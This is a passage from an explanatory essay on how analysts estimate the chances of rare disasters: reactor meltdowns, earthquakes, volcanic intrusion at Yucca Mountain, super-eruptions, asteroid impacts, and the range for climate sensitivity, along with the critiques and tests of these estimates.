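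That result is less damaging to risk assessment than it looks, because the accidents happened in older reactors whose own assessments were far less optimistic. According to Rose and Sweeting, the mean estimates in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1990 study and a German study of 1980 ranged from one in 250,000 to about one in 2,900. The observed world rate of one in 6,900 is within that range. Raju replies that even if safety had improved exponentially, the manufacturers' figures would remain virtually impossible to reconcile with the accidents. This is a good argument against treating the new reactors as a continuation of the old trend, but it is weaker against a manufacturer who says a new design has broken with that trend, since these designs have little operating experience.

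Raju's starting assumption matters more when the claimed rate is closer to the observed one. Treating all rates as equally likely gives ten times as much weight to rates between one in 1,000 and one in 100 as to rates between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. With three accidents in 20,600 reactor-years, the chance that the true rate is as low as Rasmussen's is then 2%. If each tenfold range gets equal weight instead, the chance is 9%. Neither result rules out Rasmussen's estimate, but both suggest that it was too low.

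Estimates of whether the industry has learned from experience are just as sensitive to the data. Rose and Sweeting found no clear improvement in 16 incidents and accidents listed by the *Guardian*. In Sovacool's larger collection, the annual probability of an incident or accident fell from 0.01 per reactor in 1963 to 0.004 in 2010. That collection includes 54 events at American reactors, but only about 15 would be expected if they had the same rate as reactors elsewhere. Rose and Sweeting could not tell whether American plants had more events or more thorough records.

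*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) also used Poisson methods to study events that caused at least $20 million in damage. It reported that a distribution with more variation than the Poisson fitted the yearly counts somewhat better, which suggests that simple Poisson intervals are too narrow. *Risk-Informing Nuclear Reactor Safety* (2024) starts from the difficulty risk assessments have had in predicting actual accidents. It focuses on core damage from losing power and cooling, and argues that analysts should also count the financial, social and political harm.

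### What Rasmussen's team foresaw

A study can get the overall rate roughly right for the wrong reasons, so it also matters whether the accidents resembled the ones in the trees. Three Mile Island partly did. It began with a small leak, which the team had ranked as a greater risk than a large pipe break, and the containment kept most of the radioactivity inside, as the team had predicted for such an accident. But the operators also misread their instruments and switched off pumps they needed, and Bartel notes that the trees for Surry had no such sequence. The two plants are not directly comparable, though, because Three Mile Island had a different steam generator design.

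The team had also identified the loss of all alternating current as an important route to a meltdown. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission did not issue a rule on this until 1988. At Fukushima, the earthquake was larger than Japan's hazard maps had allowed for, but emergency power kept the cores cool until the tsunami knocked it out.

Raju uses Fukushima's 13 backup generators to show how the arithmetic can go wrong. If each had a one in ten chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of exactly 12 failing together would be about one in 100 billion. The tsunami disabled 12 of the 13. *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?* (2021) identifies a related assumption in the standard calculation, that the events starting accidents occur independently of the condition of the plant's protections. A flood violates that assumption if it both causes an emergency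 and destroys the equipment for dealing with it.

Calculating the risk for one reactor at a time also leaves out the danger that reactors pose to their neighbours. An explosion at one Fukushima unit spread radioactivity around the other units and hampered work to save them. Lewis's group had already criticized the 1975 study's treatment of fires, earthquakes and human error, the last two of which played a part in the later accidents.

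Robert Budnitz, a member of that group, nevertheless concluded some 40 years later that the team had missed no important accident sequences and that its frequencies were "more or less right". His conclusion is fair for the broad types of accident but harder to defend for the details, because the misread instruments and the flooded generators turned manageable faults into meltdowns.

### Downer's objection

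The sociologist John Downer thinks no amount of improvement will make such numbers trustworthy. *Disowning Fukushima* (Downer, 2013) argues that a reactor's true failure rate is too low to check by observation, and that calculating it requires too many assumptions to establish the answer. Widening the error bars does not help, because they cover only the uncertainties that analysts have recognized. An accident that nobody imagined can make the estimate wrong by several powers of ten.

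Downer also asks why the accidents have damaged confidence in the calculations so little. He finds four recurring defences. One is that the assessment did not really fail, because the tsunami was larger than the one the plant was required to withstand. Downer answers that choosing which flood to plan for is part of the assessment. Another is that the failed plant was unlike the rest, but Fukushima's reactors were an American design, and 23 similar ones were still running in the United States.

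A third defence is that operators or regulators broke the rules. Downer accepts that many did, but says that people in every large organization break rules and that an assessment that leaves this out is wrong in the same way as one that leaves out earthquakes. The last defence is that experts have found and fixed the error. Downer replies that they can't show they have found all the other errors.

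His best evidence is historical. In 1983, four years after Three Mile Island, the head of the IAEA's safety division wrote that a meltdown of that type was "practically impossible" in reactors of the Chernobyl design. After Chernobyl, Western officials called it a Soviet accident, and after Fukushima, commentators blamed Japanese culture. Accidents can't count against the estimates if each one is treated as an exception.

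Analysts can sometimes justify excluding an accident, as in the table's row for light-water reactors. But an analyst who excludes Chernobyl because of its design must also exclude the years that similar reactors ran safely. The analyst should also say which reactors an estimate covers, and do so before one of them has a meltdown.

In *The Aviation Paradox* (2016), Downer contrasts reactors with jetliners, whose reliability he thinks people can know. Part of the reason, according to the earlier paper, is that jetliners have made billions of flights and had thousands of accidents, and their makers change designs cautiously. Engineers have had far fewer reactor accidents to learn from, and the public would not tolerate thousands more.

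### Replies and near misses

Defenders of risk assessment can answer that the plants have changed. Research on operator error expanded after Three Mile Island, and after Fukushima the Nuclear Regulatory Commission found that its assessments had given too little weight to threats to emergency generators. Downer agrees that such changes make reactors safer but asks how many accidents it will take before the numbers are accurate. And if today's plants differ greatly from those of 1979, defenders can rely less on the thousands of reactor-years before the changes as evidence of how safe today's plants are.

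A better reply is that the method is mainly useful for finding and ranking weaknesses, which does not require an accurate total. Small leaks and power failures deserved more attention than they were getting in 1975, whether the true rate of core melts was one in 20,000 or one in 5,000. Downer's practical complaint is about a different use of the numbers, officials treating a very low probability as a reason not to prepare. At Fukushima, workers borrowed torches from nearby homes to read the gauges, and according to the plant's former safety manager, the emergency plans did not mention cooling the core with seawater.

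Analysts can use near misses to test parts of the calculation without waiting for a meltdown. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's accident sequence precursor programme examines events at operating plants and estimates how likely each was to lead to core damage. Suppose 100 reactors have ten serious faults between them in a year, and each fault had a one in 1,000 chance of ending in core damage. That gives 0.01 expected accidents in 100 reactor-years, or one per 10,000 reactor-years.

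Checking against near misses uses many more events than the three famous accidents, and it can show that initial failures happen more often than analysts assumed in the trees. But the check is only partly independent, because analysts use the same kind of trees to estimate whether the remaining safeguards would have failed. If the trees omit a shared cause of failure, the near-miss estimate will usually omit it too.

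In *Expert Opinion and Statistical Evidence*, Apostolakis and Mosleh (1979) first estimated the core melt frequency from operating experience, including near misses. They then updated it with Rasmussen's figure, which they treated as the opinion of a single expert whose credibility was open to question. His figure could therefore influence the estimate without overriding the operating record. A 2003 Massachusetts Institute of Technology study, quoted in *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments* by the campaign group WISE International, likewise advised keeping "actual historical risk experience in mind" because of the uncertainties in the calculation method.

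Before 2011, one often-cited estimate of the chance of a severe accident was one in 100,000 per reactor per year. If that had been true of reactors worldwide, the chance of three or more accidents by now would have been about one in 800, so the estimate was almost certainly too low for the world's fleet. Confirming a rate that low for future reactors would take about 300,000 reactor-years without a meltdown, or more than 700 years at the fleet's present size.

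## How are rare earthquakes and eruptions given annual probabilities?

Seismologists can't start from the failure rates of separate parts, as reactor analysts could with pumps and valves, so they start from small earthquakes, which happen often. Earthquakes become rarer with size in a regular way, so seismologists count the small ones and extend the pattern to sizes that may be missing from the local record. They then calculate how strongly each possible earthquake would shake a given place. The method is called probabilistic seismic hazard analysis (PSHA). Its goal, according to Field's *Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis (PSHA)*, is to find the rate at which shaking at a site will exceed each level "given all possible earthquakes".

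### From small earthquakes to large ones

In the 1940s, the seismologists Beno Gutenberg and Charles Richter found that a simple formula describes how earthquakes thin out with size:

log N = a − bM

M is the magnitude, N is the average number of earthquakes per year of that magnitude or larger, and the logarithm is to base ten. The constant a depends on how active the region is, and b measures how quickly earthquakes become rarer as they get larger. In most regions b is close to 1, so earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each one-unit increase in magnitude.

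Suppose a region averages one earthquake a year of magnitude 5 or larger, and b is 1. Earthquakes of magnitude 6 or larger then occur about once every 10 years, magnitude 7 or larger once every 100 years, and magnitude 8 or larger once every 1,000 years. A century of records has only about a 10% chance of including an earthquake of magnitude 8 or larger, but the rate can still be estimated from the smaller ones.

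That rate is sensitive to b. A magnitude 8 earthquake would occur about once in 500 years if b were 0.9, and about once in 2,000 years if b were 1.1. The rate also depends on the line continuing to magnitude 8, which the century of records can't show.

The line can't continue forever, because a larger earthquake needs a larger area of fault to slip, or more slip, and both have limits. In *Engineering Seismic Risk Analysis* (1968), the paper that founded PSHA, the civil engineer Allin Cornell took a formula that other researchers had fitted to 1,953 years of Turkish earthquakes, with a b of 0.644, and assigned all of the earthquakes to a fault system 650 km long. The formula gives a magnitude-8 earthquake about once in 860 years and a magnitude-9 about once in 3,800. If the fault broke along its whole length and to a depth of 20 km, magnitude 8 would require the two sides to slip by about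 three metres on average. Magnitude 9 would require about 90 metres, far more than anyone has seen.

Cornell used the unlimited line for his calculations, but he warned that there were too few large earthquakes to support this or any other assumption about them, and that magnitudes might have an upper bound. Analysts now normally choose a maximum magnitude for each source of earthquakes. Slides from the Bureau of Reclamation, which runs many American dams, give typical maximums for earthquakes on unidentified faults: about 6.5 in the western United States and about 8 in the centre and east. The limit is lower in the west, even though the west is more active, because large faults there are easier to find, so analysts can usually model their earthquakes separately.

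### From earthquakes to shaking

Before Cornell, seismologists often gave engineers a single figure, such as the "maximum credible" intensity of shaking at a site. Cornell complained that such figures seldom had a clear definition, and he suspected that seismologists gave more cautious ones for more important projects. He thought the engineer should decide how cautious to be, because the engineer knew what extra strength would cost. To make that decision, the engineer needed to see how quickly the risk fell as a building got stronger.

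Cornell's method starts with a list of every source that could affect the site. A source may be a fault, a small cluster of past earthquakes, or a wide area where an earthquake could happen anywhere. Each source has an annual rate of earthquakes and a Gutenberg-Richter line that gives the proportion at each magnitude. A ground-motion model then gives the shaking at the site for each magnitude and distance. In the formula Cornell took from studies of southern California, intensity rises by 1.5 grades on the 12-grade Mercalli scale for each unit of magnitude, and falls by about 1.7 grades each time the distance doubles.

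The final step is to add up the contributions. The table does this for the region described above and one level of shaking. The chances in the third column are invented. They are low for small earthquakes because most small earthquakes happen too far away to cause that much shaking.

| Magnitude | Earthquakes per year | Chance that one exceeds the chosen shaking at the site | Contribution per year |
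|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 6 | 0.9 | 0.05% | 0.00045 |
| 6 to 7 | 0.09 | 0.5% | 0.00045 |
| 7 to 8 | 0.009 | 5% | 0.00045 |
| 8 or larger | 0.001 | 50% | 0.00050 |
| All | 1 | | 0.00185 |

Shaking at the site should exceed this level about once in 540 years. Repeating the sum for weaker and stronger shaking gives a hazard curve, which shows the annual rate of exceeding each level. If the analyst rules out earthquakes of magnitude 8 or above in the region, the last contribution disappears and the figure becomes once in 740 years. The effect is larger for very strong shaking, which only the largest earthquakes are likely to cause.

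The same paper shows how to assign a rate to an event with no local record. Cornell imagined a site with two faults to the northwest. The nearer one had no recorded earthquakes, but its geology resembled that of the other fault, so he gave it a similar level of activity. By the figures in his table, the nearer fault contributes about 40% of the annual risk from strong ground acceleration. Without it, the acceleration he expected once in 200 years would occur about once in 330. The estimate for the fault therefore depends on a geologist's judgment that the two faults are alike, which is a choice of reference class.

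Cornell suggested repeating the calculation over a grid of points to make a map. The United States Geological Survey (USGS) used essentially his technique to make a probabilistic map of ground acceleration in 1976. Many countries now have such maps and base their building codes on them.

### What a 475-year return period means

Many building codes use the level of shaking that has a 10% chance of being exceeded at a site within 50 years. If stronger shaking occurs at random, once every T years on average, the chance of having none in 50 years is e^(−50/T). That chance is 90% when T is about 475 years, which engineers call the return period.

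Shaking with a 475-year return period has about a 63% chance of occurring at least once in any 475 years, and its chance of occurring next year is the same whether it last happened a decade or a millennium ago. Cornell conceded that this constant probability does not fit elastic rebound theory, in which a fault slowly builds up strain and an earthquake releases it, so that a fault should be safer just after it has broken. He kept the assumption because the record of large earthquakes, excluding aftershocks, did not clearly contradict it, and because few regions had enough data to estimate anything more complicated.

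An earthquake in July 2025 gives some support to his caution. It had a magnitude of 8.8 and struck off Kamchatka in eastern Russia, on much the same stretch of plate boundary that had produced a magnitude-9 earthquake in 1952. An analyst who assumed that the strain would take centuries to build up again after 1952 would have put the chance of the 2025 earthquake far too low. One case can't show that the chance of a large earthquake is unrelated to how long ago the last one struck, but it shows the danger of relying on a regular cycle.

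### Logic trees and the SSHAC procedure

A single hazard curve covers only aleatory uncertainty. Analysts handle epistemic uncertainty, such as doubt about the maximum magnitude or the right ground-motion model, with a logic tree. The tree branches wherever experts disagree or are unsure, and each branch's weight reflects how credible the experts find it. Each path through the tree produces its own hazard curve.

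For example, an expert might assign a degree of belief of 0.3 to the view that the region in the table can have earthquakes above magnitude 8, and 0.7 to the view that it can't. The annual rate is 0.00185 under the first view and 0.00135 under the second. Weighting the two rates by these degrees of belief gives a mean of 0.0015, or about once in 670 years.

A mean can depend heavily on a branch that few people believe. If a tree gives a 10% weight to a rate of one in 10,000 and a 90% weight to one in a million, the median is one in a million, but the mean is about one in 92,000. More than nine-tenths of that mean comes from the 10% branch.

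American regulators faced this problem in the 1980s, when separate expert studies calculated the earthquake hazard at the same nuclear sites and got different answers. In a 2007 presentation, Kevin Coppersmith, who ran several such projects, recalled that the medians were similar but the means differed greatly. He attributed the gap to differences in whether the studies used interviews or questionnaires, how they shared data, whether the experts met, and how the studies combined their answers.

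In 1997, the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) published the final version of its standard procedure for dealing with this. The procedure has four levels. At the simplest, a small team reviews and weights the published models. At the most elaborate, a panel of experts works for a year or more, and each member builds a complete logic tree.

Participants at the higher levels have separate jobs. Proponents argue for a particular model, and specialists present data. Evaluators must consider every credible model, including those of their rivals, and assign the weights. They question one another in workshops and can change their assessments after seeing preliminary results. Independent reviewers follow the project from the beginning instead of reading only the final report. The experts do not have to agree, because the aim is to represent the range of views that well-informed specialists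 would hold.

USGS (2009) reviewed several of the larger SSHAC projects, including one for Swiss nuclear plants and three for a proposed waste site in Nevada. After Fukushima, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission told American plant owners to recalculate their earthquake hazard with current methods and data, and the owners drew on SSHAC studies.

### Magma at Yucca Mountain

The waste site was Yucca Mountain, where the US government planned to bury highly radioactive waste about 300 metres underground. A small volcano, Lathrop Wells, erupted about 20 km south of the site 80,000 years ago. *Evaluating Igneous Activity at Yucca Mountain* (Hinze, Marsh and colleagues, 2008) places that eruption in a series spanning ten million years. Nobody had found a volcanic intrusion within the planned repository, and the Department of Energy wanted an annual probability that one would reach the repository.

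Coppersmith and Perman (1996), in *Probabilistic Volcanic Hazard Analysis for Yucca Mountain, Nevada*, applied the committee's approach, with Cornell among their advisers. They endorsed the committee's view that the main pitfalls of such studies are "procedural rather than technical in character". The panel consisted of ten earth scientists, with seven from universities, research institutions or a consultancy, two from the USGS, and one from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which had studied volcanism at the site for years. The project held four workshops and two field trips over about 18 months. The project team interviewed each expert alone between the third and fourth workshops, and the experts could revise their answers after discussing everyone's interpretations.

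The question was how often magma would enter the repository over the next 10,000 years. This included both eruptions and dikes (sheets of molten rock that cut through the ground and may never reach the surface). It did not include what would happen to the waste.

In the simplest model that Coppersmith and Perman describe, the analyst divides the number of past volcanic events by the number of years and by the area over which they occurred. The analyst then multiplies by the area of the repository, enlarged to allow for the length of a dike. Suppose geologists count eight events in 1.8 million years and estimate that one in 300 would hit the repository. The annual probability of a hit is then about 15 in a billion.

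Every part of this calculation was debatable. Some experts used only the last one or two million years, while others went back five million or more. Some expected most future volcanoes to form in the nearby basin of Crater Flat, while others assumed the probability fell gradually with distance from past eruptions. They also disagreed about how many old volcanoes lay hidden under sediment. The project team calculated the frequency for every combination in each expert's logic tree and weighted the ten experts equally. Elsewhere, as on Montserrat, volcanologists have weighted experts by their test scores.

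The combined mean was about one in 67 million per year, with a 90% interval from one in 1.9 billion to one in 20 million. The individual experts' means ranged from one in 625 million (Wendell Duffield) to one in 30 million (George Thompson). Coppersmith and Perman attribute Duffield's low figure to his strong preference for the most recent eruptions and for restricting volcanoes to Crater Flat.

That is a twentyfold spread, but differences between experts accounted for only about a third of the total variance. The rest was uncertainty that individual experts expressed about their own models. The largest part of that uncertainty came from estimating a rate from so few eruptions, which another panel of geologists could not have changed.

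The project team tested whether a different panel would have changed the answer. It made 1,000 random draws of ten names from the actual panel, allowing repeats within each draw, and the mean stayed fairly stable. This shows that no single expert determined the result. The test can't detect a mistake that all ten experts shared, which was possible because they had attended the same workshops and studied the same data.

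Even a small change in the panel's mean can matter when a regulation sets a threshold. Federal rules allowed the department to ignore any event with less than one chance in 10,000 of occurring within 10,000 years, or about one in 100 million per year. Four experts had means below that threshold and six had means above it. A panel of only the five experts with the lowest means would have averaged about 0.65 in 100 million, and the department could have left magma out of its safety case. Because the full panel's mean was slightly above the threshold, the department had to model what magma would do to the waste.

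The age of the rocks provides a rough check on the estimate. The repository lies in volcanic ash deposits almost 13 million years old, with no known dike inside its boundary. Assuming that the rate has been steady and that geologists would have found a dike, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about one in four million per year, which is 15 times the panel's mean. Rasmussen's figure for meltdowns was 300 times lower than the limit he could get from his operating record, so the panel had to rely on its models much less than he did. The check also counts against the most pessimistic claims in the dispute over the site, which ran as high as one in a million per year.

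### What new data did to the estimate

In 1999, an aerial magnetic survey suggested that more volcanoes were buried near Yucca Mountain than the panel had assumed. The department convened a new elicitation in 2004 and drilled into the suspected volcanoes. *The impact of new data on an expert elicitation* (2008) reports that most of the buried rock was more than five million years old. The youngest buried group was 3.9 million years old and lay 20 to 25 km south of the mountain.

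The drilling removed one reason to raise the estimate, but the 90% interval still widened. It now ran from about six in ten billion to one in ten million per year, with an upper end twice as high as before. The mean rose slightly and the median fell slightly. The experts had considered more theories about where and when volcanoes form, and more complicated shapes for the intrusions. In the *Probabilistic Volcanic Hazard Analysis Update (PVHA-U) for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2008), for instance, one expert assumed that future volcanoes were more likely to form in the Amargosa trough, a geological structure that contains the mountain and whose northern and southern ends are hard to locate.

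The wider range after years of research probably means that the 1996 range was somewhat too narrow, because a range can cover only the theories its experts considered. The two ranges still overlap almost completely, and the original mean lies well inside the new range.

The figures given to the public looked much more precise. A fact sheet from the Yucca Mountain Project put the chance of disruption at one in 63 million per year, and the chance of avoiding it at "about a 99.9999984 percent chance." High Country News' *DOE and the volcano* gives the same estimate as one in 6,250 over 10,000 years. This is a little higher than the 1996 mean, and *The impact of new data on an expert elicitation* gives a slightly higher figure still, about one in 60 million per year. The differences probably reflect changes in the repository's layout. They are tiny compared with the ninetyfold range of the 1996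 interval, and the fact sheet's nine digits obscure that uncertainty.

### The largest eruptions and asteroids

A local estimate can use the volcanoes around one site, but an estimate for the world's largest eruptions needs a global record. That record gets worse with age because erosion and later eruptions destroy the deposits. In *The global magnitude–frequency relationship for large explosive volcanic eruptions*, Rougier, Sparks and colleagues (2018) used a statistical model that allowed for missing eruptions. They estimated that a super-eruption, which ejects at least a trillion tonnes of material, happens about once in 17,000 years, with a 95% interval of 5,200 to 48,000 years. That interval barely overlaps with an influential 2004 estimate of once in 45,000 to 714,000 years.

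Geologists know of two such eruptions in the past 100,000 years, Toba in Indonesia about 74,000 years ago and Taupō in New Zealand about 25,000 years ago. At one per 17,000 years we would expect about six, and the chance of two or fewer would be about 7%. Either the period was unusually quiet, some eruptions are missing from the record, or the central estimate is too high. Two eruptions are consistent with the long end of the interval. Evidence for somewhat smaller eruptions is better because they are more frequent and leave traces in polar ice. In *Nature* in 2022, Michael Cassidy and Lara Mani drew on ice cores to put the chance of an eruption this century on the scale of Tambora, which killed tens of thousands of people in 1815, at about one in six.

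Asteroid impacts follow a similar pattern, with many small bodies for every large one. In *The flux of small near-Earth objects colliding with the Earth*, Brown, Spalding and colleagues (2002) used satellite records of about 300 fireballs over eight and a half years, most of them from bodies one to ten metres across. They extended the trend in these records to larger bodies and estimated that an explosion like the one that flattened a Siberian forest at Tunguska in 1908 happens about once every 1,000 years.

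The extension can fail even when it is short. In 2013, a body about 20 metres wide exploded over Chelyabinsk in Russia. A later analysis led by Peter Brown, who had also led the earlier study, suggested that impactors tens of metres wide might be up to ten times as common as telescope surveys had implied.

Astronomers can count the asteroids more than a kilometre across, so they no longer need to extrapolate for bodies of that size. About 1,000 of these asteroids have orbits that come near the Earth's. On average, each has about a two-in-a-billion chance per year of hitting the Earth, which gives one impact in roughly 500,000 years. Astronomers have found more than nine-tenths of them and calculated that none of those will hit the Earth in the next century. The remaining risk for that period comes mostly from the few they have not found.

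Tracking an asteroid can change its estimated chance of impact within days. In February 2025, the calculated chance that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032 rose to about 3%, then fell almost to zero as astronomers measured its path more precisely. The orbit had not changed, and all the uncertainty was epistemic. Unlike seismologists, the astronomers had a well-tested theory, so they needed only a few more observations to be nearly certain of the answer.

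### The dispute after Tohoku

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake of magnitude 9 struck off Tohoku, in northeastern Japan, and caused the tsunami that flooded Fukushima. The official forecast had allowed for earthquakes of only about magnitude 8 there, which release about a thirtieth of the energy. Forecasters had divided the plate boundary into segments. Several of these broke together in the 2011 earthquake, although the forecasters had assumed that the segments would mostly break separately.

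Robert Geller, a seismologist at the University of Tokyo, responded the next month in *Shake-up time for Japanese seismology*. He pointed out that every Japanese earthquake since 1979 that killed ten or more people had struck an area marked as relatively low hazard on the national map. He concluded that all of Japan was at risk and that seismologists could not reliably rank its regions. In *Why earthquake hazard maps often fail and what to do about it* (2012), Stein, Geller and Liu added the destructive earthquakes in Wenchuan, China, in 2008 and Haiti in 2010 as further examples. They asked map-makers to test their maps against simple alternatives, such as a map with the same hazard across a whole region.

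Mulargia, Stark and Geller (2017) went further in *Why is Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis (PSHA) still used?*, arguing that the method had never passed an objective test, that its assumptions conflict with earthquake physics, and that no existing method gives reliable estimates. Years earlier, the statisticians Philip Stark and David Freedman had examined a USGS forecast of a 70% chance of a large earthquake near San Francisco before 2030, and found no standard meaning of probability that fitted it. It was not a frequency, because the period would occur only once, and the forecasters had not presented it as anyone's personal belief.

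Defenders answered that the critics had misread the maps. In *Have Recent Earthquakes Exposed Flaws in or Misunderstandings of Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis?* (2012), Hanks, Beroza and Toda argued that a few surprising earthquakes can't discredit a statement about probability. If 100 separate regions each have a 10% chance of exceeding their mapped shaking within 50 years, about ten should exceed it. A critic who looks only at places that have just had a disaster will keep finding those ten. Geller's list has this weakness because it starts from earthquakes that killed people and leaves out the areas where little happened.

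The reply works less well for Tohoku, because the forecast had effectively left out a magnitude-9 earthquake rather than given it a low probability. The error was therefore in the model. The defenders could fairly say that the fault lay in the inputs, and that someone could have run the same calculation with a higher maximum magnitude. But the critics' complaint was that nobody knows which maximum to use.

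Geophysicists can estimate the size of the largest earthquakes from plate movement as well as from the record of past earthquakes. Plates converge at a measurable speed, and earthquakes must eventually account for much of that movement. In *Tohoku Earthquake* (2013), Kagan and Jackson calculated how large the biggest earthquakes would have to be to do this, and got a maximum of about magnitude 9 to 9.7 for all the world's subduction zones, where one plate slides beneath another. They also found that the historical record alone was too short to reveal this maximum. A forecaster who used the same reasoning before 2011 would have allowed for a magnitude-9 earthquake off Tohoku.

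Dividing faults into segments can still mislead. Before a magnitude-7.7 earthquake struck Myanmar in March 2025, many seismologists had been watching a stretch of the Sagaing fault about 300 km long that had not had a large earthquake since 1839. Solène Antoine, Jean-Philippe Avouac and colleagues (2025) used satellite images to show that more than 500 km of the fault had slipped. To avoid this problem, recent models for the United States and California let earthquakes jump between segments, which adds large earthquakes that a model with fixed boundaries would exclude.

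### How anyone can test a hazard map

Testing a 475-year estimate at a single site would take thousands of years of observations, but researchers can instead compare many sites at once. For example, if a 475-year map is correct, shaking should exceed the mapped level at about two-thirds of sites over 510 years. The sites are not independent, however, because one large earthquake shakes hundreds of towns, so a long list of sites may contain only a handful of separate tests.

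Brooks, Stein and Spencer (2016) tried this with 510 years of Japanese records in *Comparing the Performance of Japan's Earthquake Hazard Maps to Uniform and Randomized Maps*. They first checked whether shaking had exceeded the mapped level at the right fraction of sites. By that measure, the official maps did worse than maps with the same hazard everywhere and maps with the hazard values shuffled at random. They then compared the predicted shaking at each place with the strongest shaking on record there, and the official maps came closer than both alternatives. Geller's uniform map therefore matched the overall level of hazard better than the official maps did, but was worse at showing where the hazard was. His claim that seismologists can't distinguish regions looks too strong, although the official maps also failed the test implied by their own definition.

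Hazard maps for California seem to overstate the shaking. *The California Historical Intensity Mapping Project* (Salditch et al., 2020) collected more than 46,000 reports of shaking from 62 earthquakes over 162 years. The observed shaking was lower than hazard models predicted, and comparisons in Italy and Japan had found the same. The maps may be too pessimistic, the reports may miss the worst-shaken places, or California may have had a quiet 162 years. Tohoku showed the opposite pattern, but a map can overstate the hazard in most places and still badly understate it in one where the assumed maximum is too low.

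Forecasts of how often earthquakes happen are easier to test than maps of rare shaking. From 2006 to 2011, an experiment in California compared several teams' forecasts of where earthquakes of about magnitude 5 or larger would occur. Thirty-one such earthquakes occurred, and one of the best forecasts was based on the locations of much smaller earthquakes. This supports the first step of PSHA for magnitudes with enough earthquakes to count, but it provides little evidence about magnitude 8 earthquakes.

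Fragile rocks can extend the test over thousands of years. Strong shaking would topple a precariously balanced boulder, so one that is still standing sets a limit on how strongly the ground has shaken since it reached that position. Rood, Rood and colleagues (2020), in *Earthquake Hazard Uncertainties Improved Using Precariously Balanced Rocks*, studied seven such boulders near the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. They calculated how much shaking each could survive, estimated how long each had stood, and discarded branches of the plant's logic tree under which the rocks would almost certainly have fallen. For shaking expected once in 10,000 years, this reduced the mean estimate by 27% and roughly halved the range of uncertainty.

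The rocks can only lower an estimate, because an area where every boulder has fallen provides no comparable limit. They are most useful at very low probabilities, where the method has a known weakness. Modern ground-motion models allow shaking to vary between earthquakes of the same size and distance, and the usual statistical curve for that variation has no upper limit. When analysts extended a 1998 earthquake study for Yucca Mountain to one in 100 million per year, the same frequency that mattered for magma, the calculation gave shaking stronger than any instrument had recorded. Researchers then looked for physical limits on how hard the ground could shake, and for old rock formations near the site that such shaking would have broken.

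## How does climate science put a range on future warming?

Climate scientists also estimate something outside the written record. The air held about 280 parts per million of carbon dioxide before industrialization, and no human society has lived with twice that amount. People are already adding the carbon dioxide, so climate scientists estimate how much the planet will warm in response, rather than how often something happens, as seismologists do.

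The standard measure is climate sensitivity, the eventual global warming from doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. For today's climate it has a single true value that nobody knows, so nearly all the uncertainty about it is epistemic. A published range therefore describes what researchers believe about that value, and better evidence should narrow it.

### Why the range has a long upper tail

Doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere makes the Earth retain more heat. The latest full estimate of this extra heating, called the forcing, is 3.93 watts per square metre. It comes from *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks and Climate Sensitivity* (Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues, 2021), a chapter in the sixth assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research.

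The planet then warms until it sends the same amount of extra heat back to space. The net feedback is the extra heat that escapes for each degree of warming, so

warming = forcing ÷ net feedback

If 1.3 watts per square metre escape for each degree, the eventual warming is 3.93 ÷ 1.3, or 3.0°C.

Warming would be much lower without amplifying effects. A warmer surface radiates more heat, which limits the warming, and *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?* (Roe and Baker, 2007) gives about 1.2°C for a doubling of carbon dioxide if nothing else changes. But warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat, and melting snow and ice expose darker surfaces that absorb more sunlight. Clouds also change, and they are the largest source of uncertainty.

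Because the feedback is on the bottom of the fraction, overestimating it causes a larger error in the warming than underestimating it by the same amount. If the true feedback is 1.8 instead of 1.3, the warming is 2.2°C, which is 0.8°C lower than estimated. If it is 0.8, the warming is 4.9°C, which is 1.9°C higher.

Roe and Baker express the amplification as a fraction, f, and divide 1.2°C by 1 − f to get the warming. The result is 3°C when f is 0.6, 6°C when it is 0.8 and 12°C when it is 0.9. When f is 1, the formula has no finite answer, which would mean runaway warming.

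Their formula also shows why decades of research had barely narrowed the range. Suppose the best estimate of f is 0.65, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 0.2. The chance of a sensitivity between 4.5 and 8°C is 18%. If researchers halve the standard deviation to 0.1, the chance is still 18%, because as much probability moves into this range from higher temperatures as moves out of it to lower ones. The chance of exceeding 8°C, however, falls from 16% to about 2%.

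Roe and Baker correctly predicted that the IPCC's next range, in 2013, would not differ greatly from its 2007 one, but the range narrowed in 2021. Their formula describes what happens when researchers study only the feedbacks. Researchers can still rule out high values with other evidence, such as the temperature of past climates.

### From Charney's range to the sixth assessment

The first influential range came from a group of nine scientists led by the meteorologist Jule Charney, who met for five days in July 1979 at the White House's request. Their report, *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (Charney, Arakawa et al.), relied mainly on five simulations from two American laboratories. Only one of the simulations had been published, and the group learned of two others through personal communication.

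The simulations gave warming of 2 to 3.9°C. Charney's group judged that one laboratory's models underestimated how much snow, ice and water vapour amplify warming, and that the other's overestimated it. The group took 2°C from the first laboratory as a lower bound and 3.5°C from the more realistic of the second laboratory's models as an upper bound. It found no strong damping effect that the models had missed, and lowered the lower bound by 0.5°C. It raised the upper bound by 1°C to allow for uncertainty about high clouds. The resulting range was 1.5 to 4.5°C, with 3°C the most probable value.

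Charney and colleagues called their bounds "at best informed guesses" and admitted they could never be sure they had not overlooked some effect. Rasmussen's team had the same difficulty with missing accident sequences.

The IPCC kept this range through its first three assessments, changed it slightly in the fourth, and returned to it in the fifth. The table shows how the meaning of the range became more precise over the years.

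| Assessment | Range for climate sensitivity | Probability that the true value is inside |
|---|---|---|
| Charney report, 1979 | 1.5 to 4.5°C | None stated |
| IPCC, 2007 | 2 to 4.5°C | At least 66% |
| IPCC, 2013 | 1.5 to 4.5°C | At least 66% |
| IPCC, 2021 | 2.5 to 4°C | At least 66% |
| IPCC, 2021 | 2 to 5°C | At least 90% |

The 2013 range therefore left up to a one in three chance that the true value lay outside it, so its upper end of 4.5°C was not a worst case.

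### Combining three kinds of evidence

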